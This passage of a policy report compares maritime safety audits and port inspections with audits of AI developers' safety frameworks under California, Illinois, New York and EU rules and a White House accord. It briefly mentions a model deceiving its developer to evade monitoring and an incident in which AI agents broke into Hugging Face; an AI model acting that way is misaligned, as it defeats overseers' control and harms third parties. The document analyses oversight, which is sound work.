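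The accident study also found failures in companies' own verification and review, which accounted for 81 of the 478 causal factors and occurred in 38 of the 94 cases. The main problem was that companies did not notice when practice on board had departed from the required standard. Certification auditors rely partly on records of the company's internal audits, so when an internal auditor misses a bad habit, the external auditor is more likely to miss it too.

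### The value of a clean audit

A simple calculation shows how much a clean audit should reassure anyone. The figures are invented. Suppose that 50 out of 100 ships have a serious gap between their procedures and their practice, and that auditors never report a gap on a ship that doesn't have one. The value of a clean result then depends entirely on how many of the real gaps the auditors catch:

| | Audit that detects 20% of gaps | Audit that detects 80% of gaps |
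|---|---|---|
| Ships with a gap that the auditor finds | 10 | 40 |
| Ships with a gap that the auditor misses | 40 | 10 |
| Ships with a clean audit | 90 | 60 |
| Chance that a ship with a clean audit has a gap | 40 ÷ 90 = 44% | 10 ÷ 60 = 17% |

Before the audit, any given ship had a 50 percent chance of having a gap. A clean result from the weaker audit lowers that chance only to 44 percent, so a charterer learns little from the certificate. A clean result from the stronger audit lowers it to 17 percent, which is useful but still leaves one certified ship in six with a serious gap.

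Repeating a weak audit helps less than one might hope. If each audit had an independent 20 percent chance of finding the gap, a ship would need seven clean audits in a row before the chance of a gap fell to 17 percent. At one audit every two and a half years, that would take at least 15 years. In practice, the audits are not independent. If one auditor misses a problem because it occurs only at sea, the next will probably miss it too, because that auditor also visits in port.

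False alarms weaken the evidence further. If the auditor who detects 20 percent of serious gaps also raises findings on 20 percent of ships without one, a clean audit leaves the chance of a serious gap at 50 percent. An auditor who records many trivial non-conformities may therefore seem strict but provide no evidence about serious gaps.

The same calculation shows why the difference between 9 and 50 percent matters. If half the ships in every fleet deserved a non-conformity, the RO with the lowest rate would catch 18 percent of them and the RO with the highest would catch at least 90 percent. The real difference between the auditors is probably smaller, because the fleets differ. But nobody has measured it, and without that measurement an outsider can't judge how far to trust either RO's certificates.

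Readers of an AI developer's compliance review would have the same difficulty. A report of no breaches is weak evidence of compliance unless there is reason to think the reviewers would have caught most breaches.

### How audits still help

An audit can improve a ship without revealing much about it. Half of the stakeholder groups in the IMO study said certification was effective and audits were generally useful. Others said certification was not working as it should. Most thought the result depended on the auditor's competence, how the audit was done and how closely the flag state supervised the RO.

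The findings are evidence that audits have some benefit. For most of the organizations that supplied data, at least a fifth of audits led to a non-conformity that the company then had to correct. Maintenance was the most common subject, and even an audit that covers only maintenance may prevent an engine failure. Auditors can also stop a ship from sailing, which gives a master who wants a repair a strong argument to make to the company's office.

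Flag state officials told the panel that their fleets performed worse after they delegated certification to ROs. If they were right, the quality of an audit affects how companies run their ships, so audits are not pure ceremony. But the officials may have been biased towards their own inspectors, and their fleets may have changed in other ways at the same time. Delegation also has practical advantages. An official from a large flag state said that a government office could never cover so many ships around the world without ROs.

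Audits also burden the people they are meant to protect. Fourteen seafarers in the panel's survey commented on audits by flag states and ROs, and eight complained about the workload and pressure that audits and port inspections put on the crew.

Nobody has measured whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Researchers have done little work on maritime auditing, and *Ensuring the Quality of ISM Audits* (2023) describes even the legal framework for it as sparsely researched. Much of the benefit may come before the auditor arrives. For example, if a crew repairs the lifeboat engine because an audit is due, the repair is useful even if the auditor never checks it. How long the engine keeps working is less certain, since the next audit of a cargo ship may be more than two years away.

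## Inspections that found what certification audits missed

A certification auditor comes on a date agreed with the company, spends about a day on board, and usually works for an organization that the company chose and pays. A port inspector instead answers to the government of the port, and an oil company inspects a tanker because it may put its own cargo on board. If these inspectors find serious problems on ships that recently passed their audits, regulators may be able to improve the audits by copying some of these arrangements.

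The terms of an inspection that matter most are who chooses the inspector, what the inspector looks at, how much warning the company gets, and what happens after a finding. The best experiment on these terms comes from outside shipping, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Economists there changed how factories' pollution auditors got their work and pay, and sent other people to repeat the auditors' measurements in visits called back-checks.

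| Check | Who chooses the inspector | What the inspector looks at | Notice | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification audit | Usually the company | Files, equipment, interviews, sometimes a drill | The company helps set the date | A plan to correct the fault; for major findings, the ship stays in port |
| Port inspection | The port's government | Certificates, equipment, records, sometimes a drill | The company does not set the date | Repairs, detention, an extra audit |
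| Back-check in Gujarat | The researchers | The same pollutants that the auditor measured | None | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors |

### How port inspectors judge a safety system

Port inspectors do not audit the SMS, according to guidelines published by Deutsche Flagge. The port authorities of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, the European counterpart of the Tokyo pact, separate inspection from auditing more strictly. Their *Guidelines for the Port State Control Officer on the ISM Code* (2025) leave verification of the SMS to the flag state and the company. The guidelines also note that inspectors could read the manuals only on ships whose language they know, so checking manuals would treat ships unequally.

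Inspectors therefore start from the condition of the ship. Suppose an inspector finds a lifeboat engine that won't start, a fire door that won't close and a fire pump with no pressure. Any of these could be bad luck. The inspector must judge whether the faults, singly or together, show that the company's safety management has failed, and whether the failure is serious enough to detain the ship. Several minor faults together can be enough. If the failure doesn't justify detention, the company has three months to correct its system. If it does, the ship stays in port until the flag state has carried out a safety management audit.

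Good paperwork gives a company little protection against this kind of inspection. If the engine doesn't start, a log that records a successful test the day before will make the inspector more suspicious.

However, the Paris rules bar inspectors from considering safety management on ships with interim certificates, even though these ships have had the shortest audits. Inspectors can still report a broken engine, but they won't examine what it reveals about the company's safety management system.

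Before a ship detained for failed safety management is released, the inspector confirms that the flag state's audit has taken place, but Paris MoU instructs inspectors not to evaluate the contents of the audit report. The ship can therefore leave after an audit by the same RO that certified it before. One port official told the panel behind the 2024 IMO study that he could watch a repaired lifeboat engine start, but had to trust that a safety system had been repaired.

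The next inspection is a better test because the inspector goes back to the equipment, whereas ROs often close a finding on documents alone. Once three months have passed, an inspector who boards the ship looks again at the areas where the faults were and can detain the ship if the faults have come back. The test depends on the ship calling at another port in the region.

### The Tokyo figures

Port authorities in the Tokyo region carried out about 317,000 inspections between 2013 and 2023. Inspectors recorded at least one ISM deficiency in 16,307 of them and detained the ship in 4,247 of those cases. A ship needs a valid certificate to trade, so most of these ships had presumably passed their latest audit. The detentions are strong evidence that certified ships can have serious failures of safety management, but weaker evidence that auditors missed those failures, because some must have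 developed after the audit.

The trend is harder to interpret. This table uses the Tokyo figures in the IMO study:

| Year | All inspections | Inspections with ISM deficiencies | Of these, ships detained | Share detained | Uses of the code for "multiple elements" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 31,018 | 2,329 | 577 | 24.8% | 0 |
| 2019 | 31,372 | 1,241 | 313 | 25.2% | 0 |
| 2021 | 22,732 | 792 | 212 | 26.8% | 0 |
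| 2022 | 24,894 | 909 | 329 | 36.2% | 382 |
| 2023 | 30,887 | 1,190 | 447 | 37.6% | 449 |

The first and last rows show that inspections with ISM deficiencies fell by about half in ten years, while the share of those ships that inspectors detained rose from 24.8 to 37.6 percent. The other figures give little evidence that failures became either rarer or more serious.

Most of the fall came before the pandemic, so a shortage of inspections cannot explain it. Better safety management might explain it, but it should also have improved other results. Deficiencies of all kinds fell by only 20 percent, and inspectors detained ships almost as often in 2023 (4.3 percent of inspections) as in 2013 (4.5 percent). Inspectors may instead have become less inclined to attribute defects, such as a broken pump, to the company's safety management system.

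The share detained stayed between 23 and 27 percent from 2013 to 2021, then jumped to 36 percent in 2022. That year, inspectors began to use a deficiency code for failures in multiple elements of the ISM Code. They also almost stopped using the code for "other" ISM failures, which had covered more than a third of ISM deficiencies in 2020 and 2021.

The way Tokyo inspectors counted seems to have changed too. In 2013 they recorded 3,100 ISM deficiencies in 2,329 inspections, or about four for every three inspections. In 2023 they recorded 1,190 in 1,190 inspections. The Paris rules use the same code number for an ISM deficiency and allow only one per inspection, however many failures lie behind it. Tokyo inspectors seem to have adopted a similar limit, though they kept separate codes for single subjects such as maintenance. This is an inference from the numbers, but exactly one deficiency per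 inspection is unlikely to be a coincidence.

A change in coding would not by itself make inspectors detain more ships. Inspectors let 580 ships with ISM deficiencies go in each of 2021 and 2022, so the whole increase in ships with ISM deficiencies in 2022 came from detentions. Total detentions rose by 38 percent that year, while inspections rose by 10 percent. Ships may have deteriorated during the pandemic, or inspectors may have become stricter. The new practice may also have led inspectors to add an ISM deficiency once they had decided to detain a ship. The totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the percentages for 2013 and 2023 should not be treated as two points on a trend.

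One company representative complained to the panel about a very big increase over the last couple of years in inspectors calling ordinary defects failures of the ISM Code. The number of inspections that found ISM deficiencies rose by half between 2021 and 2023. But total inspections rose by 36 percent as ports recovered from the pandemic, and the number that found ISM deficiencies in 2023 was still slightly below the 2019 level.

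The number of deficiencies recorded also depends on which subjects inspectors concentrate on. Deficiencies in emergency preparedness rose from 229 in 2014 to 451 in 2015, then fell to 180 in 2016. Inspectors probably looked harder at emergency preparedness in 2015, since crews' knowledge of the procedures is unlikely to have worsened and recovered so quickly.

### What port inspectors miss

Port inspectors visit ships far more often than certification auditors do. In 2023, 27,544 ships called at ports in the Tokyo region, and inspectors boarded two thirds of them at least once. An inspector therefore has a good chance of boarding a ship before its next audit, and may find faults that the auditor missed or that developed soon after the audit.

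But port inspectors find much the same kinds of fault as auditors. Between 2019 and 2023, maintenance was the most common subject for both, and accounted for 24.4 percent of the port inspectors' ISM deficiencies. Only 1.4 percent concerned the master's authority and 0.1 percent the designated person ashore, subjects the ROs' auditors also rarely raised. About a third of the port inspectors' findings had no specific subject, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but both sets of findings have the same gaps. Being independent of the company doesn't help port inspectors fill these gaps, because they, like the auditors, see the ship only at the berth.

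Port inspectors also have little time. One official told the IMO panel that the crew were already tired and the ship might sail in six hours. Inspectors were therefore "scratching the surface" and often looked at records instead of checking that the crew had done the work.

Records of working hours show how that can go wrong. The IMO study cites research by Bhatia and colleagues, including the panel's leader, Michelle Grech, that compared two sources on whether seafarers got the required rest. Compliance was at least 90 percent in a port inspection campaign focused on the subject, but between 11.7 and 16.1 percent in a survey of 4,860 seafarers.

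The two sources probably did not measure exactly the same thing, and overworked people had more reason to answer the survey. But even if four out of five of the seafarers who reported violations were mistaken, about 17 percent would still have had too little rest, compared with at most 10 percent in the inspections. The most likely explanation is that inspectors read rest-hour forms that were false. In the panel's own survey, 14 seafarers described falsifying records to hide long hours. A port official called these forms one of the biggest frauds on ships, and said he had never found a ship whose forms showed anyone working too long.

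This is the clearest case in shipping of one check, a questionnaire, finding what another missed. The seafarers who answered it knew how long they had slept, and they had less to fear from a researcher than from an inspector who might detain their ship.

Inspectors can also do little when a ship complies with an inadequate document. Each ship has a certificate from its flag state that sets the smallest crew it may sail with. All the groups the panel interviewed said many of these certificates set the number too low for safe operation, and some described owners shopping around for the flag with the lowest number. A port inspector compares the crew list with the certificate. If the crew meets the minimum, there is normally nothing to report, even if it is too small to maintain the ship. One official said that when inspectors raised such concerns, the flag state might reply that the crew was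 large enough, and the matter ended there.

The power to detain ships also creates problems. Half of the groups complained that port inspectors treated safety management inconsistently, and a company representative said that inspectors in some parts of the world used inspections to obtain bribes. The IMO study cites two analyses, one of 125,259 Tokyo inspections and one of European ports. Both found differences between countries and attributed them to the make-up of inspection teams and the inspectors' backgrounds, but concluded that port inspection improves safety.

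Severe consequences for a company can also make its crew less honest. An RO told the panel that some companies set themselves a target of zero non-conformities, so masters would fight any finding. A seafarer wrote that people still lost their jobs over a deficiency or a detention. A crew in that position has good reason to hide faults from the inspector, and perhaps from the company's office too.

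### The company with 20 findings

A shipping company's representative told the panel that some of the company's ships and offices had gone through flag state audits "without a single finding", and that within weeks a port inspector or an oil company had found 20. Twenty faults could hardly all have appeared in that time. The representative also had no obvious reason to make the company's own ships sound worse than they were.

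The remark is still one person's recollection, without dates or names of ships. Many of the 20 findings might have been trivial, and an inspector who records minor defects such as faded labels will report more findings than an auditor who doesn't. The representative also did not separate what port inspectors found from what oil companies found, so the remark cannot show which was more thorough.

An oil company has more reason to be thorough than an RO does, because it can hire another tanker and a spill would involve its own cargo. But oil companies' checks did not stop officers from falsifying forms at the two tanker companies that Bhattacharya studied, which carried cargo for BP and Shell. A customer that looks closely at a tanker's equipment may get safer equipment without learning whether the crew's records are true.

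### Watching the work

Bhattacharya found late and false records by spending weeks on board. A regulator could not do that for every ship, so it needs quicker ways to observe a crew at work.

A drill is the most practical activity for an auditor to watch. Three of the ROs that supplied data recorded 1,187 non-conformities about drills and exercises, or 7.7 percent of their findings on ships, but only 180 about whether the crew understood the SMS. Drills evidently give auditors something definite to write down. But the IMO data do not separate non-conformities found by watching a drill from those found by reading the drill log, so they don't show how much an auditor gains by watching.

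Some port inspectors watch drills and act on what they see. A company representative complained that inspectors had detained ships because, in the inspectors' opinion, the crew had done a drill incorrectly. The complaint may well be fair, because two experienced officers might disagree about whether a fire team worked well together, though not about whether a lifeboat reached the water. Inspectors could avoid some of these disputes by telling crews in advance what they will measure, such as the time it takes to get water from a hose. They could do this without revealing the date of the inspection.

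Auditors can also check when the crew or the office made a record, as well as what it contains. One seafarer described managers ashore who panicked in the weeks before an audit and reviewed months of safety meetings within minutes of each other. Each review would look normal in the file, but an auditor could spot the pattern in a few minutes if the company's software recorded when each one was entered. This is a single account, but Herdzik called this kind of preparation common and hard to detect.

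### A trial of auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each plant that was likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board.

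The scheme had safeguards similar to those in shipping. Auditors needed specific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put 233 of the plants under a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

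- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- For a random fifth of the auditors' readings, staff from an engineering college went to the plant unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

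Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Auditors could make money at that price only by skipping some of the measurements.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect checks. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings lay just under the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. The auditors had evidently invented readings that were low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious.

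Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent. Suspiciously many readings still lay just under the limit, so the new system did not end false reporting.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the trial did not improve reporting merely by attracting better auditors. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, and the new system gave them a reason to report what they measured. Training would therefore have done little good in Gujarat, although people in shipping often blame weak audits on poor training.

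A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up the most, while those slightly over the limit had changed little.

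Duflo and colleagues connect this to the board's penalties. The board could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so those plants risked the most from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system raised that group's average. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

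### Which part of the Gujarat system worked

The trial tested the four parts together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business, and back-checks alone would be a weak deterrent. If nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests would be tempted to make up the results, whoever assigned the work.

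The study does have some evidence on individual parts. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy, and nothing similar happened under the old system. This evidence is weaker than the main result because other things might have changed at the same time. Auditors who had just been back-checked at an old-system plant also became more accurate at such plants, apparently because they realized they could be back-checked again.

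Back-checks are powerful because an auditor who cheats usually does so more than once. Suppose that an auditor files false reports on ten plants, and that each has a 20 percent chance of a back-check. The chance that at least one false report meets a back-check is about 89 percent:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Plants under both systems knew the date of the auditor's visit in advance and could have reduced their emissions for the day. Reporting still became much more honest, because auditors did not know which of their audits a second team would check. A shipping regulator that cannot send auditors to ships unannounced, for the practical reasons auditors give, could still send a second team unannounced to some of the ships that have just had an audit.

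Such a regulator would find back-checks harder than they were in Gujarat, because two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a crew understands its procedures, while two people who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers. The ship will also have moved, and some of the crew may have gone home. Back-checks would work best on things that stay the same for a few weeks and that anyone can test. A second team could start the lifeboat engine, compare the air meter's stored readings with the entry permits, and ask the crew what the auditor had asked them. If ships with clean audits from one RO failed these tests much more often than ships with clean audits from another, the flag state would know whether a low rate of findings came from good ships or lenient auditors.

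Flag states already do some of this. Officials told the IMO panel that they audited their ROs, observed some of the ROs' work and compared the results with their own inspections. But practice varies widely, and one RO said that oversight ranged "from annual visits to nothing at all". Observing an auditor also differs from a back-check, because an auditor who knows the flag state is watching will probably be more careful that day.

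The Gujarat trial is much stronger evidence than anything on ship inspections, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system and their pollution was measured independently. But it covered two years of pollution audits in one Indian state, while the researchers were raising the money for the fees, so we can't infer that the same reforms would cut false reports by 80 percent on ships. It does show that paying and checking auditors differently can change what they report, and that rules on qualifications and rotation can fail when the client still chooses the auditor.

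### The changes IMO is considering

In 2024 the panel recommended changes to address several of the weaknesses in certification audits. It asked IMO to consider setting time frames for audits and a minimum number of auditors, to have auditors observe drills, and to tighten the rules on closing findings. It wanted ROs to report more to flag states. It also wanted a ship's safety management documents to stay on board when the ship changes company, so that the auditor at a brief interim audit could compare them with the new manager's promises.

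The panel's boldest proposal on audits was that flag states use different ROs for a ship's safety management and for its other surveys. Some people had told the panel that a single RO knows the ship better, but the panel thought the conflict of interest far outweighed this. With separate ROs, an auditor's findings would no longer embarrass a colleague who had surveyed the same ship. But the company could still choose and pay both ROs, and none of the panel's main recommendations would end that. Compared with the Gujarat trial, these recommendations would do more to improve what auditors see and less to change their reasons for reporting it.

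The panel also proposed a procedure for reporting breaches of the Code to the authorities, like the one seafarers already have for complaints about their working conditions, and suggested allowing anonymous reports. Masters could report breaches directly to the flag state or the port state. The rest-hours survey suggests that seafarers know much that inspectors don't, so their reports could reveal more than a longer audit would. But seafarers might not use the procedure, given that the chief mate who wrote to Anderson lost his rank after somebody else made an anonymous report.

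In June 2025, IMO's safety committee agreed to comprehensively revise the guidelines on how governments and companies should apply the Code. According to IMO's *MSC 110th session*, the work will run until 2028. The committee also decided to use port state control to help make enforcement more consistent. Revised guidelines could lengthen audits and make drills routine. Giving masters a right to report breaches, or creating a new complaint procedure, would require changes to the Code itself, as the panel had proposed.

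The revision began at a meeting of an IMO sub-committee on 20–24 July 2026. DNV's *IMO III 12* (2026) reports that the delegates identified subjects to examine and set up a correspondence group to report to the next session. They expect to consider draft amendments at the session after that. DNV is a classification society, so the guidelines will affect its own work as an auditor.

At the same meeting, delegates reviewed 59 accident investigations. The recurring problems included poor implementation of safety management systems, permits to work and entry into enclosed spaces. The delegates also asked for more analysis of the alarm that sounds on the bridge when the officer on watch stops responding, including whether anyone can trace its status afterwards. A reliable trace would give inspectors a record of the watch that is independent of the officer's own account.

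According to DNV, the delegates thought port inspections should stay risk-based and distinct from the surveys by flag states and ROs. They also continued work on training for new inspectors. Anything the sub-committee drafts will still need approval from IMO's senior bodies, so companies and ROs are working under the existing guidelines for now.

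## Who checks AI safety frameworks

No current law in the United States requires AI developers to hire an auditor for their safety frameworks before January 2028, when an Illinois requirement takes effect. Six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire one by the end of 2026. In both cases the company chooses and pays its own auditor, as shipping companies usually do.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the outside checker | Who gets the results | Cost of a failure |
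|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | No audit required | No audit results | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No audit required | No audit results | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | The developer | The public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice, with fines since August 2026 | The developer, for tests of its models; the European Commission can also appoint experts | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
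| White House accord, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | The developer | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |

### California's duty to follow the framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

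The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and internal governance. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. One subject is the use of third parties to assess risks, and a company could probably satisfy that item by writing that it calls in outside testers when it thinks they would help.

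A company that breaks its own framework violates the law. As in shipping, this gives companies a reason to write rules that are easy to keep. California partly addresses this problem by requiring a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then object if the company has loosened a promise, but no official has to approve the change.

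The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before they passed the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Even the smallest company with these duties takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for a single violation is less than a day's revenue. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers than the fine would.

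Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation, and the law creates no inspectors to find one. The Attorney General would probably learn of a violation from an employee, an incident report or the press.

Incident reports will reveal only some problems. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring counts even if no harm results, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers need not report most other near misses. Anderson thought that a ship that reported nothing deserved suspicion, but a developer could lawfully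 report nothing whether it had a hundred near misses or none.

Developers must also send the Office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The developers write these summaries themselves, and the public cannot see them.

Employees have stronger protection. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for reasonably reporting a violation of the law or a serious danger. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a demotion, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted the employee anyway. A similar rule could have helped the chief mate who lost his rank after an honest discussion of a near miss. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to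 the person who made the report.

However, these protections cover a limited group. An engineer who finds a false test log but is not responsible for managing such risks must rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators also removed contractors from the protections, although contractors may do some of the testing.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the approach of California's SB 53, which lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that legislators can use later. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may be bad ones, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The approach is reasonable, but so far California has done more to let companies set their own precautions than to check them. The paper acknowledges that the state needs better outside evaluation and must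 make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and to have it audited begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audits as the most significant difference from California's and New York's laws, which require none.

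The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act. The Act also requires the developer to follow its own safety framework, so the audit covers whether it did. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

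The law does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract will have a reason to be lenient, even though this year's fee is safe. Gujarat did limit repeat business, but this did not prevent false reports. The law also does not require anyone to repeat any of the AI auditor's work.

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require that the auditor read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for documents that might help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but they also make it harder for an auditor to compare two long records or ask a colleague for a second opinion.

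The law does not expressly guarantee auditors interviews with staff or a chance to test the models. Auditors may be able to argue that they can't do the job without both, since their report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real power. That is hard to judge from files, and auditors in shipping hardly ever recorded a problem with the designated person ashore.

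The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, with the reasons for them. The report can omit small breaches, which might reasonably include a round of tests that finished three days late, like the one Anthropic disclosed in 2024. But the auditor decides which breaches are material, and a developer that regularly hires the auditor would prefer that few be counted.

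Illinois clearly does better than shipping on publication, since shipping audit reports are confidential. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The report must list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, so readers can at least tell whether the auditors interviewed anyone or only read documents.

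The developer makes the redactions, and the state normally receives the redacted copy too. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can ask for access to the report, but the law allows redactions in that version too. A developer could therefore hide an embarrassing finding by redacting it as a trade secret, and officials might have trouble detecting this.

If an audit reveals a breach, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to have an audit carries the same penalties. The law provides for no certificate that the state could withdraw, and it doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad audit. Under the ISM Code, a major non-conformity keeps a ship in port, which gives its owner a much stronger reason to act than a developer has.

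Illinois requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's rule. Both states define incidents in the same way, so developers don't have to report most near misses in either one.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report incidents within 72 hours. It sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them, and its maximum fines match those in Illinois. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York has no whistleblower provisions of its own for AI developers, so the state will lack both auditors and protected employees, the two sources most likely to reveal a false record.

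The European Union relies more on its own officials. The AI Act sets duties for companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that summer, while Meta refused. Signatories write a safety and security framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model.

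Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also undertake to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption exists because qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company that doesn't want one has little reason to search hard. The evaluators also don't audit whether the company followed its framework, since their job is to test the model.

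The Commission can demand documents, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the closest equivalent in AI to port state control, because the developer does not choose who examines its model. But port inspectors routinely board thousands of ships every year, while the Commission's power is meant mainly for cases where it already has a concern.

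Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine AI developers for breaching the EU AI Act. The maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. A developer that sells in both places therefore risks a much larger penalty in the EU, provided that the Commission uses its power.

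### What the companies promise themselves

Anthropic's commitment to a yearly compliance review goes beyond what California or New York requires. But because the review focuses on procedure, the reviewer might confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report by the deadline and have no reason to ask whether the report was correct. Checking that would be left to the separate outside reviews of Risk Reports, which Anthropic plans to have now that it considers its threshold for automated research met.

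OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 left more to the company's discretion. It promised to work with outside evaluators if OpenAI judged that a release warranted deeper testing and suitable evaluators were available. A reviewer cannot report a breach of such a promise without first disputing the company's judgement about what the release needed. Neither this framework nor Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 promised regular outside reviews of compliance.

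This year METR has published a review of the reasoning in an Anthropic Risk Report and an investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Neither was a compliance review, but the investigation gives an idea of what serious outside work can cost.

According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for the investigation, free of charge. This made the investigation depend on the goodwill of the company under investigation, even though METR spent the free use on the work and did not profit from it. A reviewer who relies on such gifts may worry about losing them. The model METR used also belonged to the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, and models in the same family might overlook the same things, though METR may have had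 no better tool.

The computing for this investigation alone cost 40 percent as much as the maximum penalty in Illinois for a developer's first violation. If a thorough annual audit also needed several people for months, a developer might save money by skipping its first one and paying the fine. Concern for their reputation would probably stop most companies from doing that openly, but a shallow audit would also save money and would attract much less attention.

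### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives the reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

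The auditor's task is more ambitious than Anthropic's compliance review because the auditor also checks whether the controls work. A compliance review could pass a company that followed every step of its procedure for blocking dangerous requests, even if its filter missed half of them. An auditor under the accord should not pass that company.

The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

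At first it had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed some with a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| What each company promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
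| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
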